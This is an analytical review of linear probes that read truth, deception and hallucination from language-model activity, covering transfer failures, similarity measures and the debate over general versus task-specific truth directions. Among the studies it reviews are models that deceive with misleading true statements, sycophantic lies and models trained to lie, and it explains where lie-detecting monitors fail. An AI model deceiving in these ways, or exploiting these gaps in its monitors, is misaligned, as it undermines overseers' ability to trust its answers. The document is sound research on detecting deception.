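A probe for literal falsehood should give a misleading but true answer a low score. If the test set labels that answer "deceptive", the low score counts as an error. Suppose a probe detects literal falsehood perfectly, and in the test set 40% of the deceptive answers are true but misleading, while 10% of the honest answers are mistaken and therefore false. The probe flags 60% of the deceptive answers and 10% of the honest ones, so its AUROC is only 0.75. No change to the probe could raise that score without making the probe worse at detecting falsehood.

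Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Berger argues that lie detectors built from truth probes rest on the mistaken assumption that all deception is lying.

When a model gives a sycophantic answer, it can be unclear whether the model believes it. Ying and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again on behalf of an invented user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a sycophantic lie. But a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its estimate of the right answer. A probe for what the model currently represents as true would then correctly detect no lie.

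In another of their datasets, the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements violate the instruction and count as lies. A perfect probe for factual truth would have an AUROC of zero on these labels. The same label reversal may explain why Ying and colleagues' probe for this kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on ordinary truths.

Labels can be wrong even when researchers have trained a model specifically to lie, because the model may simply have learned the false answer. *Did you lie?* reports that most existing models of this kind do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and introduces 13 new ones whose written reasoning gives evidence of the conflicting belief. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activity or word probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. Because these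 models had passed a check on their beliefs, wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the drop than they would be for earlier models.

Changing the labels can also change the probe itself. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* changed the definition of "true" in the training labels and measured how far this moved the boundary of linear probes trained on activity from sixteen models. The boundary moved most when the change affected statements about things unlikely to appear in any training data, and less when it affected statements from well-known fiction. Two teams could therefore get different truth directions from the same activity if they disagree about how to label claims that are neither true nor false.

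A researcher can easily test whether a changed label explains the poor transfer by keeping the probe's scores in B and relabelling the examples using A's definition. For the dataset with the dishonest persona, that means labelling each statement by whether it is factually true. If AUROC rises to its level in A, the probe was still tracking the original variable and the poor transfer came from the labels. If AUROC stays low, other explanations remain possible, including a real change in the representation.

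### Good transfer without a shared concept

Conversely, a cue that is present in both contexts can make a probe transfer well even when the two contexts encode the variable separately. Suppose one unit carries the variable in A and a different unit carries it in B, each with an SNR of 2, so the code directions are orthogonal. A third unit carries the cue with an SNR of 6 in both contexts. A probe trained in A has weights (2, 0, 6), and the classes in B differ by (0, 2, 6). The probe's SNR in B is therefore 36/√40, or 5.7, and its AUROC is above 0.999.

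Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports perfect transfer for a deception probe. Nyoma collected honest and false answers from a small Qwen model to 12 questions each in geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

However, every false answer came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A program that searched the prompt for the word "fiction" would have done equally well, provided the word did not appear in the questions. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer tested, as one would also expect from an obvious difference in wording. It is also debatable whether the false answers were deceptive, since the user had asked for the fiction.

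Nyoma proposes training on one way of eliciting lies and testing on another, such as a bluffing game in which the model invents its own false answer. Elsewhere in the paper, a probe transferred with an average AUROC of 0.82 when both the model family and the format of the lies changed. This result is better evidence of something general, because a particular template could not explain it. But the two formats could still share a cue, such as an instruction to say something false. A stricter test would use the same role-play instructions for both classes, with a character who tells the truth in half the examples and lies in the rest. The researcher could also train a word-counting classifier like Wang and colleagues' on the same prompts. If that classifier transferred as well as the probe, the probe's good transfer would be little evidence that the model represents deception in a general way.

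## Comparing directions and subspaces directly

A transfer score depends on the angle between two code directions, but also on noise, gain and shortcut cues. To study the geometry itself, a researcher can estimate a direction or subspace in each context and compare the estimates across contexts. Four measures are commonly used for this comparison.

| Measure | Formula | Null comparison |
|---|---|---|
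| Cosine between weights | w_A·w_B / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖) | Probes trained on two samples of one context |
| Cosine between class differences | δ_A·δ_B / (‖δ_A‖ ‖δ_B‖) | Class differences from two samples of one context, and from unrelated labels |
| Principal angles | Their cosines are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B | Random halves of one context, and random subspaces |
| Alignment index | trace(Q_BᵀC_A Q_B) / (sum of the k largest eigenvalues of C_A) | New data from A, and random subspaces |

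Here δ_A is the class difference in A, meaning the average activity of the positives minus that of the negatives, and ‖δ_A‖ is its length. C_A is the covariance matrix of all the activity in A. The k columns of Q_A are A's leading directions, the perpendicular unit vectors along which its activity varies most.

### What to compare each measure with

Since a probe's weights also depend on the noise, the cosine between class differences is the better guide to the code directions. It needs two reference values, one for unrelated directions and one for identical directions measured with error. With n examples per class, two independent estimates of the same class difference have an expected cosine of about

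r = D² / (D² + 2 trace(Σ)/n)

where D is the true distance between the class averages and Σ is the noise covariance. If θ is the true angle between the code directions in A and B, the measured cosine will be about cos θ × √(r_A r_B). A researcher can estimate r_A and r_B by splitting each context's data in half, then divide them out. For example, a measured cosine of 0.3 suggests an angle of 73 degrees. If r_A is 0.5 and r_B is 0.4, the corrected cosine is 0.67 and the angle is 48 degrees. The comparison between A and B must use samples of the same size as those halves.

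Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, used both reference values. They recorded 929 neurons in five reward-related brain regions while monkeys chose between two gambles, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. For each side, they estimated the direction in which activity changed as the gamble's value rose. In all five regions, the cosine between the two directions was below the noise ceiling, the value expected for identical directions estimated from noisy data. In four regions it was also above zero, so the directions were partly aligned. Testing only against zero would have suggested a shared code, while testing only against the noise ceiling would have suggested separate codes. The code for value still generalised from one side to the other.

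Principal angles extend the cosine comparison from single directions to subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in A's subspace and any in B's. The next is the smallest angle between directions in the two subspaces that are at right angles to those already chosen, and so on. Because each step picks the best match available, even unrelated subspaces can seem to overlap. For two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space, the smallest principal angle is typically about 57 degrees.

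The alignment index is the amount of A's variance that B's top k directions capture, divided by the most that any k directions could capture. It runs from 0 to 1. Unlike principal angles, it depends on how much activity varies along each direction, so the two measures can disagree. Suppose activity in A has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and activity in B has a variance of 100 along a third direction and 1 along the second. The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the contexts share one direction exactly, but the alignment index is only about 0.01. If the variable lies along the shared direction, one probe could work perfectly in both contexts despite the low index.

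### Orthogonal subspaces in motor cortex

Some of the best evidence of orthogonal subspaces comes from monkeys that saw a target, waited for a cue and then reached for the target. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another. They found the ten leading directions of activity in each of two 300-millisecond windows, one during preparation and one around the start of the movement. The movement directions captured very little of the preparatory variance, so the alignment index was close to zero in both monkeys.

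To see how low the index would be by chance, they drew 10,000 samples of random subspaces using the covariance of activity over the whole task. Neural activity fills only part of the available space, so subspaces drawn this way overlap more than uniformly random ones. The preparatory and movement subspaces overlapped significantly less than the random subspaces, and also less than in four existing models of motor cortex.

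Two simpler explanations don't fit these data. Elsayed and colleagues subtracted the average over all reach directions at each moment, so a general rise in activity at movement onset could not have produced the result. The monkeys also didn't use one set of neurons to prepare and another to move, since most neurons were active in both windows. Instead, the correlations between neurons changed. Across pairs of neurons, correlation during preparation explained only about 10% of the variation in correlation during movement.

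*Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* (Ames and Churchland, 2019) provides the other reference value, the overlap to expect when the context stays the same. Two monkeys turned a pedal with either the left or the right arm while the researchers recorded 1,150 units (single neurons or small groups of them) across both hemispheres. The researchers found the five leading directions for one arm in one condition, such as pedalling forwards from the top, and measured how much of the variance those directions captured in other conditions. They captured 65% in one monkey and 69% in the other when the same arm was pedalling, but only 7% and 2% when the other arm was. Without the same-arm figures, the low numbers could have meant that the leading directions never carry over to a new condition. Again, most neurons were active for both arms.

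Subspaces this separate can still be closely related. Elsayed and colleagues projected the activity for all the reach directions onto a two-dimensional preparatory subspace and a four-dimensional movement subspace, then fitted a linear map to predict the movement activity from the preparatory activity. The map had an R squared of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other, and it also worked well for reach directions left out of the fitting. They describe the subspaces as "orthogonal but linked". A probe for reach direction trained on preparatory activity should fail during the movement, even though a fixed linear map relates the two patterns.

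### One read-out for two orthogonal subspaces

In a simulated network, unlike in brain recordings, researchers know exactly how later stages use the activity. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* includes tests on an artificial network of spiking neurons trained to reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle during both reaching and cycling. The network's activity during cycling was orthogonal to its activity during reaching, but its output was a weighted sum of the spikes of 1,200 neurons, with the same weights in both tasks.

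A single linear read-out, fitted to the network's activity, predicted this output with an R squared of 0.982. Its direction accounted for only about 2% of the variance, so a comparison of leading directions would probably have missed it. With only 5% of the neurons, R squared was 0.773, which suggests that a recording from a small part of a brain region could miss much of a read-out like this.

The test fits a joint probe to both tasks, so it does not show that a probe trained on one task would transfer to the other. A four-unit example shows why it probably would not. Suppose only units 1 and 2 vary during reaching, only units 3 and 4 vary during cycling, and the output is always unit 1 plus unit 3. A probe trained on reaching, with a penalty on large weights, learns the weights (1, 0, 0, 0). Its score is constant during cycling, even though the network uses the same output weights, (1,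 0, 1, 0), in both tasks. A shared map is therefore compatible with both separate subspaces and failed transfer.

However, a successful joint probe doesn't establish that a system uses a shared map. When two subspaces are exactly orthogonal, a researcher can always build a joint probe by adding two separate ones, because neither responds to the activity that the other reads. We can tell that the simulated network uses a shared map because we know its output weights.

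### Why plain cosines mislead in high dimensions

In a network with 4,000 units, the cosine between two uniformly random directions has an average absolute value of only about 0.013. A cosine of 0.15 is therefore far above this chance level, even though the directions are 81 degrees apart. But uniformly random directions are a poor standard, because activity in real networks varies much more along some directions than others. If random directions follow the covariance of the activity, the number of units matters less than the effective dimension:

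effective dimension = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

With an effective dimension of 50, unrelated directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.11, so a cosine of 0.15 could be due to chance.

A few units with very large values can also dominate a cosine, and language models have such units. Suppose two class differences both have a value of 100 in one unit, while their remaining parts have length 10 and are at right angles. Their cosine is 0.99. Tsatsos compared the directions for harmful requests in two versions of a model, and the cosine between the unscaled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he used. He therefore divided each unit's activity by its standard deviation in the original model before comparing directions.

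The cosine between probe weights also counts every direction equally, whether or not activity varies along it. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) have a cosine of only 0.20, but if the second unit never varies in B, they rank the examples in B identically. Conversely, probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the two units are uncorrelated and the second has 50 times the standard deviation of the first, the correlation between the probes' scores is only 0.10.

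### Hallucination directions across datasets

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* shows how hard a low cosine can be to interpret. The study compared the difference between factual and hallucinated answers across TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. In three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the absolute cosines between datasets ranged from 0.075 to 0.154. The study concludes that different types of hallucination, such as those that come from a lack of knowledge or exaggerate the context, activate different subspaces.

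The main support for this interpretation is a comparison within TruthfulQA. When the researchers split the questions into two groups by category, the class differences from the two groups had an average cosine of 0.85. This shows that sampling error is not the main problem, at least for TruthfulQA, and that the direction doesn't depend much on the question's topic. But both groups share the same format, answer style and labelling rules. A direction that reflected the style of TruthfulQA's false answers would also have a high cosine within the dataset and a low one between datasets, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of hallucination type from the effect of each dataset creator's habits.

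One of the study's own results points towards the second explanation. In a pilot with 817 examples, the researchers compared the direction from TruthfulQA's ready-made answers with the direction from answers the model generated itself. The cosine was −0.095, and the first direction had an AUROC of 0.48 on the generated answers. Changing the source of the answers altered the direction about as much as changing the dataset. The model's own mistakes may differ in type from the ready-made ones, and the estimate is noisy with so few examples, but a difference in hallucination type is not the obvious explanation.

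The study also reports a correlation of 0.86 between these cosines and transfer across six directional pairs of datasets. This is limited evidence of a relationship, because the pairs come from only three datasets and cosine is the same in both directions, leaving only three separate cosines.

Testing the interpretation would require several more controls:

- Split-half cosines for HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, as well as TruthfulQA.
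- The same type of hallucination in different formats, for example TruthfulQA answers rewritten as dialogue, and different types in the same format.
- Cosines between class differences for unrelated labels, such as whether an answer contains a name, to show how similar any two directions from these datasets tend to be.
- Cosines with their signs, because an absolute value of 0.15 could mean slight agreement or slight opposition.

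If the cosine stayed high when only the format changed and fell when only the type of hallucination changed, the study's interpretation would be much stronger.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

One response to the problems with the plain cosine is to weight each direction by how much activity varies along it in B. The result is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

MCS = w_AᵀC w_B / √(w_AᵀC w_A × w_BᵀC w_B)

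where C is the covariance of all of B's activity. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores in B, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The measure is therefore the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same examples from B. It ignores directions along which B's activity does not vary.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer. They used ten datasets about truthfulness, six about gender and eight standard language tasks, and ran most tests on Llama-3.3-70B. For each pair of datasets, they trained the target probe and estimated the covariance on half of the target data, then measured the transferred probe's AUROC on the other half. A linear fit predicting AUROC from the Mahalanobis cosine had an R squared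 between 0.935 and 0.994 in every condition, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the plain cosine.

Correlations between units were essential. When Ying and colleagues used only each unit's own variance, R squared for the standard language tasks fell from 0.94 to 0.002. Scaling each unit by its standard deviation, as Tsatsos did, therefore deals with very large units but may leave most of the problem unsolved.

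#### Why it predicts transfer

The close fit follows from some short algebra. Suppose the two classes in B are equally common, with a class difference δ and a noise covariance Σ. The covariance of all the activity is the noise plus the spread between the class averages:

C = Σ + ¼ δδᵀ

The ideal target probe is w_B = Σ⁻¹δ. Let z be its signal-to-noise ratio, so that z² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is then

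w_AᵀC w_B = w_A·δ + ¼ (w_A·δ) z² = (w_A·δ)(1 + z²/4)

The factor in the last bracket depends only on B. The numerator depends on the transferred probe only through w_A·δ, the distance between B's class averages along the probe's weights.

Let s be the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio in B, which is w_A·δ divided by √(w_AᵀΣ w_A). Working out the denominator in the same way gives

MCS = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

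When z is large, this is close to s/√(4 + s²). AUROC is Φ(s/√2) if the scores are normally distributed. The Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC are thus two ways of expressing the same quantity, s:

| SNR of the transferred probe (s) | Mahalanobis cosine, large z | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

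Both columns level off at high values of s, so plotting one against the other cancels most of the curvature. The resulting curve has a slope of about 0.56 near the centre and flattens only when transfer is almost perfect.

Ying and colleagues show that the straight line no longer holds when the assumptions are not met. In the first two rows below, the standard method gave an R squared of 0.98 on the same data.

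| Change | Effect | R squared |
|---|---|---|
| Noise covariance Σ in place of C | The measure becomes s/z, and AUROC follows an S-shaped curve | 0.83 |
| Class difference in place of the fitted target probe | The target probe is no longer close to the ideal one | 0.79 |
| Classes that even the best probe separates poorly (simulated, z from 0.1 to 2) | Each task has its own slope | 0.67 |
| Classes of very unequal size (simulated, as low as 0.4% in one class) | The slope becomes steeper | 0.84 |

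#### Why it is not independent evidence

As z grows, the Mahalanobis cosine approaches the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels in B, coded as +1 and −1. The study's data were close to this limit, with z estimated above 20 for every dataset. Overfitting probably explains much of this, because a probe with a true z of 20 would make almost no errors on new data. The estimates came from the target probe's training examples, which were fewer than the units in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe that fits its training examples perfectly can reproduce their labels, so comparing another probe's scores with its scores is much like comparing them with the labels.

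A low Mahalanobis cosine therefore confirms that transfer is poor but does not identify the cause. The earlier probe with weights (1, −0.8) cancelled noise in A but failed in B because the second unit's noise there had a standard deviation of 10. The code direction was the same in both contexts, and the Mahalanobis cosine between this probe and the ideal probe for B is 0.17. If the noise were instead independent with a standard deviation of 1 in both contexts, and the code directions were 83 degrees apart, the transferred probe would have the same AUROC of 0.57 and the same Mahalanobis cosine of 0.17.

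The Mahalanobis cosine also needs labelled examples from B, which the researcher could use to calculate the transferred probe's AUROC directly. It still describes how similarly two probes behave on a dataset better than the plain cosine does. But if a paper reports both failed transfer and a low Mahalanobis cosine, the two results amount to a single piece of evidence.

### Rotation without loss of transfer

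Directions can also change noticeably with almost no effect on transfer. Tsatsos tested his harmful-request probes on versions of the same four models trained to follow instructions, as well as on the versions trained on another model's reasoning. Across both kinds, the direction of the class difference between unsafe and safe XSTest prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But the original probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 when he applied it unchanged to the later versions.

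Part of the reason is that cosines fall slowly at small angles. Rotating a class-difference probe by θ preserves a fraction cos θ of the available separation, by the earlier formula for equal, uncorrelated noise. At 30 degrees, that fraction is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.88. At 60 degrees, the AUROC would still be 0.75.

The probes did better than this simple model predicts. For the versions trained on another model's reasoning, the angles imply that the transferred probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, but they kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was at right angles to the probes' weights, where it cannot affect their scores. He treats this as an exploratory finding because it rests on only four models.

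He also checked whether the rotation was specific to harmfulness. He built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than average. After the models were trained on another model's reasoning, these directions had rotated by amounts similar to the harmfulness direction, and the one for prompt length had rotated further than it in every model. Without these controls, a researcher might have concluded that the training had specifically changed how the models represent harmful requests.

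### Models with no common coordinates

Different versions of one model have corresponding units, but two models trained independently do not. Unit 17 of one has no special relationship to unit 17 of the other, so the cosine between their code directions is meaningless. A probe moved from one to the other should fail even if both models organise their examples in exactly the same way.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each example by its relation to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. If h(x) is the model's activity for example x and aᵢ is the i-th anchor, coordinate i is the angle between the two activity vectors:

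rᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) )

With 300 anchors, every example has 300 coordinates, however many units the model has. In the main method, h(x) is the activity from all the model's layers, joined into one long vector. Rotating all the activity or multiplying it by a constant leaves the angles between examples and anchors unchanged, but adding an offset changes them because they are measured from zero activity.

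Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and units per layer, so a researcher can apply a probe from one directly to the other. Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes performed at chance when moved this way, while probes on anchored coordinates transferred strongly. Across six models, anchored probes for the correct answer to two-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, averaged an AUROC of 0.96 both within a model and after transfer. On TruthfulQA, the average was 0.89 within a model and 0.73 after transfer. Across four models, probes that predicted whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct scored 0.82 within a model and 0.75 after transfer.

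The ordinary probes therefore scored at chance because of the coordinates. But agreement in anchored coordinates is a weaker similarity than a shared code direction. Two contexts within one network could use orthogonal subspaces and still have the same angles between examples, much like the preparatory and movement activity that Elsayed and colleagues found to be linked. An ordinary probe would not transfer between them, and neither would anything in the network that reads a fixed direction.

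Some of the good results may also come from probes detecting which option the model is about to choose, which is usually the correct one. This would explain why transfer was worse to models that answered less accurately. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate model on TruthfulQA, and probes from every other model scored near chance when transferred to it, although a probe trained on its own activity did well.

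Anchored probes can also fail for other reasons. On the mathematics task, the probe chosen for transfer to GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the pool, had an AUROC of 0.52, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79. Bakker and Louizos mention one possible cause, which is that GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its parts. Another possibility is that the angles depend on all the activity at once. If the signal for correctness is only a small part of that activity, differences in the rest could hide a pattern that the models share.

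## The dispute over truth directions in language models

Researchers disagree about whether a language model has one direction for truth, which a single probe could read on any subject, or a separate direction for each kind of task. Some trained probes on single datasets, saw them fail on other datasets and concluded that the directions are separate. Others trained one probe on many datasets, saw it succeed on all of them and concluded that a general direction exists. Both the failures and the successes have many possible causes.

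### Early results on transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe to separate correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA answers but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which came from three other kinds of task. Accuracy averaged about 70% for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and 77% for the better of two probes on Mistral-7B. Ten training examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the gain came mostly from the variety of datasets.

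Both results are hard to interpret. The probes had no constant b and predicted "correct" whenever w·x was above zero, so an offset could account for part of the fall from 82% to 54%. AUROC would have shown how much. The later success may have come from a probe trained on many datasets learning to recognise GPT-4-turbo's style, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for most of the datasets that had only one correct answer. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model on data that included the test datasets. It then told true from false news summaries in one dataset with 99% accuracy but reached only 70% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, so the false summaries evidently had some feature that was easy to spot.

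Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models answer questions from ten datasets, then trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Most probes scored above 0.5 when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. But they rarely beat a baseline that used only the model's output scores for the words of its answer, except between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that language models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

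The baseline is a useful control because transfer might come from a general confidence signal, but it does not show that the codes are separate. The model computes its output scores from its activity, so a confidence signal that works across tasks is shared, even if it is not a signal of truth.

Orgad and colleagues also reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which can raise scores because it counts a complete reversal as perfect transfer. With a standard error of 0.05, even useless probes would average 0.54 on this measure. They chose the layer and word position that suited each test dataset and trained the probes from other datasets there, which could lower scores if those datasets' own signals were weak at that layer and position.

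### Evidence for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues made the most detailed case for separate directions. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini questions from seven datasets and used another language model to judge the answers. The datasets were Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (questions about a passage), BioASQ (biology), and SVAMP and GSM8K (mathematics). For each dataset, they trained a probe on the activity at the end of the answer.

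Transfer was measured by AUROC within each task, so an offset or a uniform change of scale cannot explain the losses. Neither can a lack of readable signal in the new task, because each result was compared with the AUROC of a probe trained on that task. The pattern was similar in all three models, at two layers and at two word positions, so it was not specific to one measurement. Noise, limited data and shortcut cues remain possible explanations. In GSM8K, for example, longer problems may be harder, and a probe that tracked length would predict errors there but not in trivia.

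The cosines between the probes' weights were mostly below 0.5, and pairs with lower cosines lost more AUROC, with a correlation of 0.59. This is evidence against a change of gain as the only cause, since weaker gain would lower AUROC without changing the weights' direction. But Azizian and colleagues go too far when they say the geometry causes the losses, because noise and shortcut cues also change the weights' direction, which lowers both the cosine and the transfer score. The cosines account for only 35% of the variance in AUROC loss, and the 42 directional pairs share just 21 cosines. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is well short of orthogonal.

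The sparse probes selected units that overlapped by more than 30% between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but by less than 15% between most other pairs of datasets. Selection was therefore not completely random, at least for those two datasets. Without a split-half control for each dataset, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from unstable selection.

Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activity with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The tasks formed distinct clusters, and correct and incorrect answers differed little by comparison. This is evidence of large offsets between tasks, but it cannot show whether the code directions differ, because t-SNE does not preserve directions. Two clusters can also be far apart even when correct and incorrect answers differ in exactly the same direction in both.

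### Evidence for a general direction

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have both general and specific truth directions. They built datasets of true and false statements of five types:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical, such as the boiling point of water.
- Logical, such as an inference from two premises.
- Fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".
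- Ethical, in which the model judges whether an action is wrong.

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type of statement transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues paired each sycophantic answer in that dataset with an honest answer to the same question. In one version, they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, which made every sycophantic answer factually wrong and every honest answer right. The probes still failed, so a mismatch between lying and factual error cannot explain the result.

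The questions might explain the poor transfer. The model answered university and school science questions by naming a letter, which is quite different from stating that a triangle has three sides. A helpful control would remove the invented expert from the prompt and test whether the probes could distinguish right letters from wrong ones. If they failed there too, the problem would not be specific to sycophancy.

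Probes for the five types also scored about 0.55 on the dataset with the dishonest persona. They would have scored close to zero if they had kept tracking factual truth, so the instruction to be dishonest must have changed the activity that the probes read. Probes trained on the dishonest-persona dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types, most likely because of the reversed labels.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it performed about as well on each as the best individual probe. They took this to mean that a general truth direction exists, and that the individual probes had failed to find it.

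Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all except ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest that post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

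The comparison is informative because it changes the model while keeping the kinds of data the same. But post-training could also have lowered transfer by changing the noise or weakening the signal. For two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger. This penalty affects the probe's weights but not the model's code directions, so the result depends partly on how the researchers fitted the probes. Comparing the class differences in the two versions would be a more direct test.

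### What training on several contexts can show

Ying and colleagues are right that failed transfer does not rule out a general direction. But a joint probe's success is weaker evidence for such a direction than it seems, because the probe can also succeed by adding separate codes together.

Suppose K contexts have code directions at right angles. The class averages in each context are s apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so each context has an SNR of s. Add the K class differences together. Their sum has length s√K, and its dot product with any one of them is s², so the SNR along the summed direction is

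SNR in each context = s² / (s√K) = s/√K

With s = 20 and ten contexts, the SNR is still 6.3 and AUROC is almost perfect, even though the contexts share nothing. With s = 2 and seven contexts, the SNR is 0.76 and AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.70.

The calculation extends to contexts that share part of their code. If every pair of code directions has a cosine of c, the summed direction has

SNR in each training context = s √((1 + (K − 1)c) / K)

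SNR in a new context = s c √(K / (1 + (K − 1)c))

The table gives the resulting AUROC when s is 2, so that a probe trained on any one context scores 0.92 there.

| Cosine between code directions | Trained on seven, tested on one of the seven | Trained on one, tested on a new context | Trained on six, tested on a new context | Trained on 40, tested on a new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
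| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

If different contexts use orthogonal codes, a probe trained jointly on several contexts can work moderately well on those contexts but scores at chance on a new one. If the codes share a component, performance on new contexts rises with the number of training contexts, because the shared component adds up faster than the context-specific ones. Performance on a held-out context is therefore a much better test of sharing than performance on the training contexts.

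Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on the same domains they had trained it on. The five truth types have something in common, since probes transfer among them. But suppose the model used one code for all five, a second for sycophantic lies and a third for lies under the dishonest persona, all at right angles to one another. If each code had an AUROC of 0.999 on its own, their sum would still have an AUROC of 0.96 in every domain. The later study of the Mahalanobis cosine reported SNRs above 20. These are probably overestimates, but the true values may still be high enough for a joint probe to succeed even if the domains shared no code.

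It is also unclear what the joint probe detects. To succeed on all the datasets, it has to give true statements a high score in ordinary conversations and a low score under the dishonest persona, so it cannot be detecting factual truth in both. It might be detecting whether the model does what the user expects, or it might be adding a truth signal from one context to an unrelated signal from another. In their discussion, Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be sums of specific ones.

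The same calculation casts doubt on part of the case for separate directions. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven individual probes, and that both did only slightly worse than each individual probe did on its own task. They argued that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other, so the directions must be nearly orthogonal. But directions with positive cosines reinforce each other, while adding orthogonal ones adds noise but no signal. In the table, seven orthogonal codes lose 0.22 of AUROC, a larger drop than the slight one Azizian and colleagues found.

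The argument for separation could still hold if activity in one task hardly varies along the other tasks' directions. Those directions would then add almost no noise, so summing them would do little harm, and the tasks would occupy orthogonal subspaces in the strict sense. A researcher could check this by measuring how much each task's probe scores vary on answers from the other tasks.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, which is a more informative test. These probes performed much worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. This is their best evidence against a fully shared code, because the quirks of a single training dataset cannot explain it. A more flexible probe that combined 16 small neural networks did no better, so the limits of linear probes are probably not the main cause either, although a flexible probe can also extrapolate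 badly.

Pooling tasks introduces a new shortcut. If the model gets most SVAMP questions right and most SimpleQA questions wrong, a pooled probe can improve its predictions by recognising the task, which does not help it rank answers within a task. But this shortcut is unlikely to be the main problem, because it would also have harmed the probe trained on all seven tasks, which did nearly as well as the probes trained on individual tasks.

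The held-out probes retained some information. In another experiment, Azizian and colleagues tried to make probes accept fewer than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With a standard method for setting the threshold, the probes accepted an average of 25% of wrong answers and 56% of correct ones. If both figures came from one task with normally distributed scores, they would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for entirely separate codes. However, the average includes factual tasks whose probes had other factual tasks in their training data, so it may overstate how much all seven tasks have in common.

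In their last test of this kind, they tried to rebuild each task's probe from any weighted sum of the other six probes' weight vectors. They used labelled answers from the target task to choose the six coefficients and an intercept. The rebuilt probe still did worse than the task's own probe, and they called this "direct evidence" of orthogonality.

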